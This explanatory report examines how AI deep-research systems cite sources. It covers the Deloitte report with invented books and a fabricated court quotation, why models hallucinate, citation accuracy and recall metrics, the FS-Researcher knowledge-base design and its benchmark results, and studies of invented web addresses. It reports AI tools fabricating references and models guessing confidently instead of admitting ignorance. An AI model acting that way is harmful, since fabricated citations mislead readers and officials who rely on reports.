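# Citation-Grounded Knowledge Bases and Unsupported Claims in AI-Written Research Reports

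## What it means for a claim in a generated report to be supported

Some AI research systems write long reports with citations from an intermediate store of notes, called a citation-grounded knowledge base. The system searches the web, saves a copy of each page it uses, writes notes in which every statement must cite a saved copy, and then writes the report from the notes alone. This should let a reader trace each claim in the report to a document, and it should reduce the number of claims that no document supports. How far it does either depends first on what it means for a source to support a claim.

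### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system the government uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The government paid A$440,000, according to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), for a report dated 4 July 2025. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Sydney University, with a book that does not exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, read the report and had never heard of the book, whose title was outside Crawford's field. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report to help the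 Australian...* (2025).

The department later released its correspondence with Deloitte, including a list of errors that a journalist sent in August 2025. The list includes two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, one of which Deloitte had cited on five pages. Crawford had published blog posts with similar titles. The list also includes a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, which Deloitte cited under the wrong title to justify a principle of software design. The journalist objected that the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality" in social security.

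Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI for "completing and formatting citations" and for summarising a legal case, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte apologised, conceded that the report had not been properly reviewed, and agreed to return the last instalment of its fee. The department had asked for A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the report in September 2025, and the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows a second round of corrections in February 2026.

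Deloitte has maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings and recommendations. That may be true, but outsiders need references to check such an assurance, and they could not depend on the ones in this report. There have been similar cases. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said...*, reports that KPMG withdrew a report on AI after UBS, the NHS and others disputed its claims about them. Vohnoutka (2026), in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake...*, reports that a US judge blocked a health policy that relied on nonexistent studies.

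### Why a language model writes things that no source supports

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. At each step, it assigns a probability to every option based on the text so far, picks one and appends it. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, and the process doesn't include looking anything up. The same process can produce references to both real and imaginary books, each with a plausible author, title, publisher and page range.

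Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. They got three titles with three different years, all wrong. Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing, which is to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any model that generates text can also do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the errors of a model after its first stage of training:

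generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous statements) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is normally small. In the case of birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the ratio in brackets is close to zero, and the data contain no pattern for predicting a date from a name. When sorting right answers from wrong ones is close to guesswork, the model must often generate errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Article titles and page numbers look much like birthdays in this respect.

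Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". It often doesn't, they argue, because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

### What retrieval changes

The usual remedy is to give the model sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the model's input. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They split Wikipedia into 100-word passages, gave the model the few that best matched the question, and instructed it to cite them by number.

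A model that cites from a numbered list of passages is much less likely to invent a book. But it still writes each sentence by prediction, which depends on everything it learned in training as well as on the passages. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a deep research system as one or more language models with web search tools that gather and analyse online material on their own and turn it into a long, cited report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system breaks the question into steps and uses what it finds at one step to decide what to search for next. LangChain's Open Deep Research, one of the systems Chen and colleagues tested, has separate components for researching, summarising, compressing the findings and writing the report. Material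 from a cited web page may therefore be rewritten several times before it appears in the finished report, each time by a model using the same kind of prediction.

### Four questions about a citation

People tend to call any bad reference "hallucinated", which runs together faults that need different checks. At least four questions are worth keeping apart.

*Does the source exist?* Crawford's supposed books fail this test. A nonexistent source is the easiest fault to find, since a library catalogue or a dead link usually reveals it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) associates this fault mainly with models that have no retrieval component.

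A claim is a single statement that someone can check against a source, and the source supports the claim if it states or entails it. Many papers call this relation "faithfulness". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives the standard test, in which a passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". Its example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage doesn't state Harrison's age, but it gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the claim passes.

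A claim must be complete before it can be checked against a source. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged supported or unsupported until the checker works out who "he" is and what date is meant, and a checker who gets either wrong will check a different claim. A sentence can also contain more than one claim. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two, and a source that covers only glass cups supports only the first.

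A model relies on a source when it uses that source to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues imagine a system that must name the capital of Germany. One retrieved document gives Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model can produce "Berlin" from its training alone and then cite the first document because it matches the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The citation is correct, and on the page it looks the same as one from a model that did use the document. If the model instead cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the cited document also fails to support the claim.

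If a source supports a claim, it hardly matters for that claim whether the model relied on the source when writing it. Reliance matters for the next claim, where the source may differ from what the model absorbed in training. A model that only matches documents to ready-made answers will write the ready-made answer anyway. Something similar may have happened at Deloitte, where a tool may have filled in references for passages that were already finished. If so, those references had no part in the writing.

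Rashkin and colleagues' framework tests whether a claim follows from its source, and they deliberately treat the quality of the source as a separate matter. An answer can therefore be wrong even when its citation is correct, as Wallat and colleagues also point out. Suppose that in August 2025 someone had cited Deloitte's report for the words of the federal court judge. The report was real and contained the quotation, and the writer might well have relied on it, but the judge had never said those words.

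Requiring every note to cite a saved document mainly helps ensure that the cited source exists. It also makes support easier to check, because the text is at hand. It does much less to ensure that the claim was based on the source, and it doesn't ensure that the source is accurate.

### Citation accuracy and citation recall

Most measurements concern support, and two fractions carry most of them.

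Citation accuracy = claim-and-citation pairs in which the source supports the claim ÷ all claim-and-citation pairs

Citation recall = claims needing a source that their citations support ÷ all claims needing a source

A hypothetical report makes ten claims that need a source. Eight have one citation each and two have none. A checker finds that six of the eight cited sources support their claims. Citation accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. Citation recall is 6/10, or 60%, because the two claims without a citation count as failures.

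The gap matters because a system can raise its accuracy without supporting any more claims. If it removes the two bad citations but keeps the claims, accuracy rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%. If it deletes all four unsupported claims, both figures reach 100%. That is an improvement in one way, but the report loses four claims, and neither figure measures whether the reader needed them.

Surplus citations can lower accuracy while recall stays high. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, give an example with three statements and eight citations. The citations fully support every statement, so recall is 100%, but only three of the eight count as supporting, so accuracy (which they call "citation precision") is 37.5%. They also count sources that support a sentence jointly. If one page supports the heart benefits of cycling and another supports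 its effect on cholesterol, both count towards a sentence that mentions both benefits.

Recall also depends on which claims need a source and where a checker may look for it. Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and the citation must be in the sentence itself. Han and colleagues let a sentence inherit a citation from an earlier sentence on which its meaning depends. In their example, a passage about solar cells opens with a cited sentence on record efficiencies. Two uncited sentences build on it, and a fourth, which claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no source anywhere. Recall for these four sentences can be at most 25% under the stricter rule, but with inheritance it could reach 75% if the one source supports all three sentences that rely on it. Studies that use different rules can therefore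 report very different recall for similar text.

Papers also use these terms inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" for the share of cited claims that their sources support, which is close to citation accuracy. Wallat and colleagues use the same term to mean that the model actually relied on the source it cited. Readers will misread a figure from one paper if they apply the other's definition.

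### The first measurements

Studies of hallucination used different terms and gave their human judges different instructions, which made hallucination hard to measure consistently. In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources to fix this. Annotators first decide whether they can understand a sentence in its context, and then whether the source supports it. Trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement when judging conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

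Liu and colleagues applied the test to four commercial AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). In February and March 2023 they gave each engine 1,450 queries, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers still read well, but the ones that judges found more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines that copied closely from web pages scored well on support and badly on usefulness because much of what they copied did not answer the question.

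Human judges are slow and expensive. A month later, Gao and colleagues published ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. It replaces the human judges with a smaller language model trained to decide whether one text entails another. The model takes all the passages cited for a sentence together as input and returns 1 if they entail the sentence and 0 if they do not. Recall is the average of these scores over all sentences. On ELI5, a set of how-and-why questions from Reddit, even the best models lacked complete support about half the time.

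Gao and colleagues also found that a model's answers can be correct without being supported by the passages it cites. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT with five retrieved passages included 40.4% of the correct short answers, and its citation recall was 73.6%. When they had it answer from memory and attached the best-matching passage to each sentence afterwards, it still included 38.3% of the correct answers, but recall fell to 26.7%. This means the cited passages failed to support nearly three quarters of its sentences.

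ALCE became the common benchmark. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine studies that reused it. But ALCE scores short answers from models that are now several generations old. Measurements on full deep research reports appear later in this report.

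## How a knowledge base of cited notes is built and used

*FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research system that keeps everything it gathers as ordinary files in folders ("FS" stands for "file system"). The system's published checklists, partial log and example folders show fairly well how the citation rule works in practice.

Zhu and colleagues built FS-Researcher mainly because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A research task can involve hundreds of web pages and a report of more than 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and the pages, the model's plans and the draft must all fit in that window. Earlier systems summarised each page as they read it and kept only the summary. Zhu and colleagues object that this can lose details and the record of where each fact came from, and that errors can accumulate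 from one summary to the next. FS-Researcher instead keeps the material on disk, where the model can open files as needed and notes can point to the saved pages.

### Two agents and one set of folders

An agent here is a language model running in a loop: it writes down a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. The first agent in FS-Researcher, the Context Builder, has one tool for searching the web and one for reading a page. It also has file tools that list a folder, search files for a pattern, read a file, and insert, delete or replace lines. With these it produces:

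- a folder called `sources/`, which holds the raw web pages (the source files);
- a folder called `knowledge_base/`, which holds the notes in subfolders with descriptive names, where each statement should carry a citation pointing to a file in `sources/`;
- a file called `index.md`, which breaks the research question into parts and maps the folders.

The agent revises the index and the folders as it learns more about the topic, rather than filling them in a fixed order, and keeps a to-do list and a log alongside them. At the end of each round, it reviews the store against a six-item checklist that Zhu and colleagues wrote by hand. If an item fails, the agent reopens the task and records the problem in the log for the next round. It stops when it finds no problems or uses up its budget, which was three rounds in the main experiments.

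The second agent, the Report Writer, then takes over the folders. Zhu and colleagues remove its web tools and have it treat the knowledge base as its only source of facts. It writes an outline first, then one section per session, and checks each section against a second checklist before moving on. A third checklist covers the finished report, and sections that fail it can go back for more work. The number of sessions is unlimited. Zhu and colleagues settled on this slow procedure because reports that the model wrote in one go tended to read like lists of facts.

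On ten sample tasks, the average run spent about eight minutes building the knowledge base and six minutes writing the report. File reads and writes took a fraction of a second.

### One figure from web page to report

Zhu and colleagues show what FS-Researcher did with one task from their test set. The task was to identify the world's ten strongest insurance companies, compare their financing, reputation, growth, dividends and prospects in China, and choose the two or three most likely to lead in future total assets.

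After ten rounds the store held 98 notes and 59 source files. One figure in the resulting report is a Solvency II ratio of 209% for the German insurer Allianz. Solvency II is the European Union's rulebook for insurers, and the ratio compares the capital a company holds with the capital the rules require, so Allianz held a little over twice what it needed. Zhu and colleagues published the folder names and extracts from the report, but not the text of the notes or the names of the saved pages. The route of the figure might have looked like this:

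1. The Context Builder searches for Allianz's capital position, opens a page of annual results and saves it as `sources/allianz_annual_results.md`. (The page and the file name are invented.)
2. In `company_profiles/allianz/overview_and_financials_5y.md`, it writes "Solvency II ratio at year end: 209%", followed by the path of the saved page. (The note file is real, but its wording is invented.)
3. It copies the figure and the path into `comparative_analysis/financing_structure_comparison.md`, next to the ratios of other insurers. (The file is real and the copying is invented.)
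4. The Report Writer reaches its section on financing, opens the comparison and writes a sentence about the insurers' "safety cushion". The sentence gives 209% for Allianz, 216% for AXA and figures for six more companies. (The sentence is real. Which file the writer opened is a guess.)

A reader who doubts the 209% figure can follow the report's reference back to the page, and anyone who has the folders can open the saved copy.

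Besides the ratios, the real sentence includes the claim that this capital supports "counter-cyclical investment and stable shareholder returns". A results page that gives Allianz's ratio does not support that claim. The sentence also compares ratios from different rulebooks, including Swiss and Canadian ones, as if they measured the same thing, so the comparison could mislead even if every figure were perfectly cited.

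The final choice is even harder to trace. After five rounds, it was Allianz, China Life and Ping An, partly because of their rank by assets. After ten rounds, it was AIA, Allianz and Manulife. Both reports give the same 209% figure for Allianz. AIA is not in the three-round report's list of the ten largest insurers by assets. Zhu and colleagues present the case as a steady improvement in evidence and don't comment on the change of answer.

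### What the software enforces

The design is meant to let readers trace each claim to a saved page, store more evidence than fits in the context window, and restrict the writer to facts already collected. Some of these benefits are better supported by evidence than others.

The design itself provides the extra room, because files on disk take up no space in the context window until the model opens them.

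The software only partly restricts what the Report Writer can use. Without web tools, the writer can't fetch a new page halfway through a paragraph and cite something that nobody saved. But it can still draw on its training. If it "remembers" a solvency ratio for Allianz, only an instruction keeps it from writing that ratio down and attaching the nearest citation in the notes. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma et al., 2026) describes DualGraph, a system whose software restricts the writer slightly more. It attaches a set of evidence items to each section of the outline and gives the writer only those items for that section, though the writer can still draw on its training.

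The citation trail depends mostly on the model following instructions. The fourth item of the checklist that Zhu and colleagues describe, "Full Traceability", has the agent ask itself whether every note contains citations that point to the corresponding source files. They describe no program that rejects uncited statements or tests whether a cited path leads to an existing file, although both would be easy to write.

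This checklist item is weaker than the rule it is supposed to protect because it applies to each note rather than each statement, so a note with twenty statements and one citation could pass. It also checks only whether citations are present. If the agent had cited a saved page about AXA for Allianz's 209%, the note would still contain a citation to a source file and pass. The agent also answers the checklist about its own notes. The Report Writer's checklist does check single statements for missing or wrongly formatted citations, but it has no item on whether the source supports the claim.

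How faithfully the agent goes through these items is also uncertain. The published log extract covers three rounds of a task about driver-assistance systems, in which the agent eventually settled for summaries of regulations it could not open. The extract includes the agent's answers on unfinished tasks, folder structure and coverage, but no answer on Full Traceability. The agent may have answered that item in a part of the log that Zhu and colleagues left out.

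"Every statement must cite a source file" is an instruction to the model, not a guarantee like "the writer has no web access". A capable model with clear instructions will probably attach citations most of the time, so the notes were not necessarily badly cited.

### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, collected from specialists with a PhD or at least five years' experience. It is the main test that Zhu and colleagues used. All five people who built the benchmark also worked on FS-Researcher. The tasks and scoring code are public, which limits the scope for favouritism, but FS-Researcher's designers knew the test unusually well.

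The benchmark gives a report two separate scores. The first, RACE, rates the quality of the report. An LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro in these experiments) decides how much weight comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability should have for the task in question, and draws up detailed criteria under each. It then marks the report and a reference report on the same criteria and adds up the weighted marks:

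RACE = 100 × report's mark ÷ (report's mark + reference's mark)

If a report and the reference get equal marks, the report scores 50. If the report gets 8 and the reference gets 7, the score is 100 × 8/15, or 53.3. The scale is compressed, so a gap of three points is larger than it looks. The reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research.

Du and colleagues compared RACE with the judgments of human experts on 50 of the Chinese tasks. RACE matched the experts' preference between two reports in 71.33% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another 68.44% of the time. So RACE predicts an expert's preference about as well as another expert does, but this is a modest standard because the experts often disagreed.

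A cleaning step removes the citation formatting before the judge reads a report, because long citations can distort the scores. RACE therefore scores only the text, and a report full of false citations could do well on it.

FACT, the second score, evaluates citations. An LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) extracts each statement, pairs it with the web address it cites, merges duplicates, fetches the page and decides whether the page supports the statement. Du and colleagues use these verdicts to calculate citation accuracy for each report and then average across tasks, so a report with ten citations counts as much as one with two hundred, and a report with none counts as zero. They also give the average number of supported pairs per report, which they call "effective citations". On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts.

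FACT leaves out claims that have no citation, so it doesn't measure citation recall. Its judge also fetches the page from the web again and compares it with the finished sentence, without opening the source file or the note. The score would be the same whether a failure came from a bad note, a mistake in writing the sentence, or a page that had since changed.

### The results

Zhu and colleagues ran FS-Researcher with three 2025 models and averaged the scores over three runs. The table shows these averages alongside the scores of two of the systems they compared with FS-Researcher.

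| System | Model | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Researcher | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.94 | 76.17% | 139.91 |
| FS-Researcher | GPT-5 | 52.76 | 60.04% | 113.23 |
| FS-Researcher | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.51 | 78.20% | 56.67 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | GPT-5 | 50.60 | 34.74% | 22.44 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.71 | 78.30% | 165.34 |

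With all three models, FS-Researcher beat every other system in the comparison on report quality. On a random 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts with checkable answers, it got 68.0% right with GPT-5, against 54.9% for OpenAI's own agent set-up with the same model. The design evidently helps a model both find information and write reports.

The citation figures are less impressive. Every statement in FS-Researcher's notes is supposed to cite a saved page, yet more than a fifth of the citations in its reports failed with its two better models, and two in five failed with GPT-5. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives rough counts. A report written with GPT-5 contained about 190 pairs of statement and citation, and some 75 of them failed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 44 of 184 failed.

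The best evidence for the design is the comparison with LangChain's system. Both systems used GPT-5, but FS-Researcher's citation accuracy was 25 percentage points higher, and it produced five times as many supported citations. Besides the notes, however, the two systems differ in their prompts, division of labour and way of writing, and any of these could have produced the gap. In the Gemini rows, which allow the same kind of comparison, citation accuracy was nearly equal, at 78.20% for FS-Researcher and 78.30% for Google's own product. Google's product also delivered nearly three times as many supported citations, but Google hasn't disclosed enough about it to tell whether it keeps cited notes.

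The scores also depend a good deal on which model is judging. When Shi and colleagues rescored the stored reports of Gemini Deep Research with GPT-4.1 as the judge, citation accuracy was 72.11%, compared with the 81.44% Du and colleagues originally found. Shi and colleagues also ran LangChain's system with GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5, and it reached 59.83%, far above the 34.74% in the table. The lower score may be due as much to how GPT-5 cites sources as to LangChain's system.

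It will be hard to settle this with newer scores. DeepResearch Bench replaced both its judges in May 2026, switching to GPT-5.5 for RACE and GPT-5.4-mini for FACT, because Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro. It keeps results from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards.

### Stacked citations

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with GPT-5 to the model's tendency to stack several citations at the end of a paragraph, which may lead the benchmark's judge to match statements with the wrong sources.

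Suppose a paragraph gives the solvency ratios of Allianz, AXA and Zurich in three sentences, with all three citations after the last sentence. Each ratio comes from that company's own results page. If the judge pairs every sentence with every citation, three of the nine pairs pass. If it pairs the citations only with the last sentence, one of the three pairs passes. Citation accuracy is 33% either way, even though everything in the paragraph has support.

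Shi and colleagues had a related problem with claims that combine several sources. Adding a graph of facts and relations to their system raised the number of supported citations per report from about 66 to 80 with GPT-5, but citation accuracy fell from 61.15% to 57.55%. They suspected that accuracy fell because the scoring requires each citation to support the whole claim by itself. When they had all the citations for a claim judged together in 20 random cases, accuracy was 90.51% with the graph and 90.41% without it.

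Changing the scoring rule produced a jump of about 30 points. If the same held for FS-Researcher, most of its failures with GPT-5 would be failures of format. But 20 cases is a small sample, and Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the test on their own reports, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Joint judging is also lenient, because a useless citation isn't penalized if another citation in the same group supports the claim.

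In any case, a stack of citations makes figures harder for readers to check. Someone who wants to check only AXA's ratio may have to open three pages to find it, or ten if the stack is larger. If the agent followed its instructions, the notes recorded which page supports each figure, and the writer dropped that information in the last step. The writer's checklist has an item on statements without citations, but it evidently did not prevent this.

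### What happens when parts are removed

Zhu and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They used GPT-5 and, they report, ten randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark.

The largest loss came from merging the two agents into one that searched and wrote in the same session. RACE fell from 52.76 to 42.41, and the insight score fell by almost 17 points. Zhu and colleagues think the single agent began writing before it had read enough. When they kept the store but had the model write the whole report in a single pass, RACE fell to 47.63. In the remaining experiment, they removed the to-do lists, checklists and logs and replaced the Context Builder's organised folders with a flat note, and RACE fell to 48.69.

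The baseline in these comparisons, 52.76, is also FS-Researcher's score on the full set of 100 tasks, but the same set-up scored 51.18 on the ten sampled tasks in another experiment. If the ablations ran on those ten tasks, 51.18 is the fairer baseline, and the losses shrink to about 8.8, 3.6 and 2.5 points. The order stays the same, and splitting the work between two agents still matters most.

All these numbers are RACE scores. Zhu and colleagues report no citation accuracy for any of the reduced versions, and RACE is designed to score reports without considering citations. The experiment with the flat note comes closest to testing the store, but it removed the folders, the index, the planning files and the Full Traceability check all at once. Zhu and colleagues also don't say whether the flat note still had to cite its sources. The ablations make a good case for gathering evidence before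 writing, and for writing in sections, but they don't show what the citation rule adds.

The same gap affects the test of longer research. Zhu and colleagues gave the Context Builder 3, 5 or 10 rounds on the ten sampled tasks, again with GPT-5:

| Rounds | Source files | Sources cited in the report | RACE | Model cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 51.18 | $6.10 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 26.8 | 52.37 | $8.16 |
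| 10 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 53.05 | $12.54 |

Going from three rounds to ten doubled the cost and the number of cited sources, and added 1.87 points to the RACE score. Most of that gain came from the first two extra rounds. Readability peaked at five rounds and then slipped, because a larger store made the writing denser and more technical. The comparison covers ten tasks and has no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

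Zhu and colleagues conclude that a richer store allows "denser and better-grounded synthesis". The reports did contain more citations, which supports "denser". But if accuracy stays the same, doubling the number of citations also doubles the number of inaccurate ones. The experiment did not measure citation accuracy, so it does not show whether the reports were better grounded.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to reduce the cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds cost $9.31 per report. The smaller GPT-5-mini needed ten rounds to reach a RACE score of 46.63, roughly level with OpenAI's Deep Research product, but cost only $2.51 per report. In another variant, GPT-5-mini summarised each web page and the main model kept only the summary in its context. This cut the cost of building the store by 47% and left RACE almost unchanged, at 51.14. However, it meant that the notes were based on a small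 model's paraphrase of each page, the sort of step that Zhu and colleagues criticise in earlier systems. They don't report citation accuracy for this variant, which would have been the most relevant measure.

### The missing test of the citation rule

A proper test would keep the model, searches and saved pages the same and vary only the notes. In one version, every statement would cite its source file, while in the other, the notes would have no citations and the writer would have to work out afterwards which page each claim came from. Comparing the citation accuracy and recall of the two sets of reports would show the effect of requiring citations in the notes.

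No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a knowledge base of cited notes. *A Tale of Two Graphs* reports several ablations, but they alter the graph and keep the store of citable evidence. *VeriTrace* (2026) tests a deep research agent with four ablations that change how the agent plans but not its evidence store or writing procedure. *DeepSurvey* (2026), on a system that writes literature surveys, includes an experiment that removes both explicit citation assignment and writing from an outline, so their effects can't be separated.

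The closest answer comes from *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different kind of agent. These agents learn from their own past attempts at tasks such as household chores in a simulated text world or orders in an online shop. After each attempt, a model writes short lessons, which are often wrong because the model is given only the outcome, success or failure, and has to guess the cause. The paper's system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the attempt, which the agent can read before it acts.

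They compared this with an agent that had the same lessons but no access to the records behind them. Over eight sets of tasks, the average score was 90.2 with the records and 87.0 without. Among tasks the agent could normally solve without any lessons, it failed 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% when it could also look up the records. With the records, wrong or misapplied lessons caused half as many of these failures.

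This is decent evidence that notes work better when an agent can open their sources. It applies only indirectly to research reports, because the lessons are advice about what to do and the outcome measured was task success, not the number of supported claims. The two agents also had different instructions. The one with the records was told to open them whenever a lesson lacked detail, came from a failed attempt or contradicted another lesson. It did so in 22% of its runs on easy tasks in the text worlds and 44% on hard ones.

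So the benefit came from links that the agent was instructed to follow, and often did. FS-Researcher's writer could do something similar, since its tools for reading files should work on source files as well as notes. But its published checklists have no item for opening a source file and comparing it with the claim, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the writer did this.

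## What saving a copy of each source does and does not secure

A citation to a saved source can be used to check a claim only if the saved copy contains the evidence for it. If the saved copy of Allianz's results page lacks the table of solvency ratios, nobody can use it to check the 209% figure.

### What goes into a source file

A source file should contain at least the page's text, its web address and the date of retrieval. A content hash is also worth having. A program computes this short string from the text, and changing even one character of the text changes the string. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which measures how often AI search engines cite different websites, uses hashes of the readable text to tell whether a page has changed from one day to the next. In an archive, a hash stored where the agent can't change it would show whether anyone had altered a file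 since retrieval, but not whether the file was complete when it was saved.

FS-Researcher stores its pages as Markdown, a plain-text format with marks for headings and tables. Converting a page to text usually loses its charts, along with any numbers that appear only in them. Tables can lose their headings or have their rows run together, which may make it unclear which insurer a ratio belongs to. FS-Researcher's reading tool can also deliver a long document in instalments, so an agent that stops after the first may save only the beginning. If a page is behind a paywall, there may be little to save beyond the headline and opening paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues mention no retrieval dates or hashes for the saved pages.

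Sometimes the file doesn't contain the page at all. A server answers a request for a page with a status code, and 200 means success. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program that doesn't run a page's scripts. About 60% returned 200. A language model labelled 20.9% of those as lacking the page's main content, though a closer review of a sample suggested that it had flagged somewhat too many. The flagged responses were refusals, tests for robots, error messages, or empty frames that a script would normally have filled. Where the content did arrive, the typical page kept nearly all of it, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and figures.

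Loading pages in a full browser recovers much of this content, but in Zhang's tests it took about twelve times as long and still missed content on 3 of 47 pages that a person checked. Zhang also used simple rules to detect useless responses, flagging any that had fewer than 930 characters, redirected to the site's homepage, or resembled the site's response to a nonsense address. These rules caught 86% of the useless responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. Without a check like this, an archive can fill up with cookie notices counted as source files.

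### Invented addresses, dead pages and changed pages

A reader who clicks on a link gets an error if the system invented the address or if a real page no longer loads, but only the first is the system's fault. A changed page is harder to notice, because it loads normally and may no longer contain what the system read.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate invented addresses from dead pages. They requested each address and counted it as non-resolving if they got no answer or any error other than code 403, which usually means that a site is refusing automated visitors. They then looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, the non-profit Internet Archive's public archive of web pages. They classed a page as dead if the archive held a copy from any date, and otherwise classed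 the address as "hallucinated".

The paper uses two collections of addresses. The first came from stored reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. The paper gives its size as 53,090, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably covers all 23 systems whose reports were available. The second contained 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered questions that experts in 32 fields had written for the ExpertQA dataset.

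The results for the ten systems were:

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | No Wayback copy | Dead, with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
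| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Between 5% and 18% of addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine. Gemini Deep Research cited an average of 113 addresses per report, about 15 of which had no record there.

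Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search, with rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the addresses in the deep research group, and OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. A comparison within one model is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suspect that writing over many steps blends parts of real addresses into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't test either idea without access to the products' internals.

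In the ExpertQA collection, 8.2% of web addresses failed, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed. Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the search tools' lists of results, not from the text of the answers, so the failures are weak evidence that the models made up addresses. They suggest that search tools regularly return pages that won't load.

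### What a missing Wayback copy proves

The Wayback Machine has never held the whole web, so a real page that died before anyone archived it will look invented. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) analyzed about a million ordinary web pages that the Pew Research Center had sampled for a study of link decay. All of them had once existed, but 27% were dead by 2023, and the Wayback Machine had copies of about half of the dead pages.

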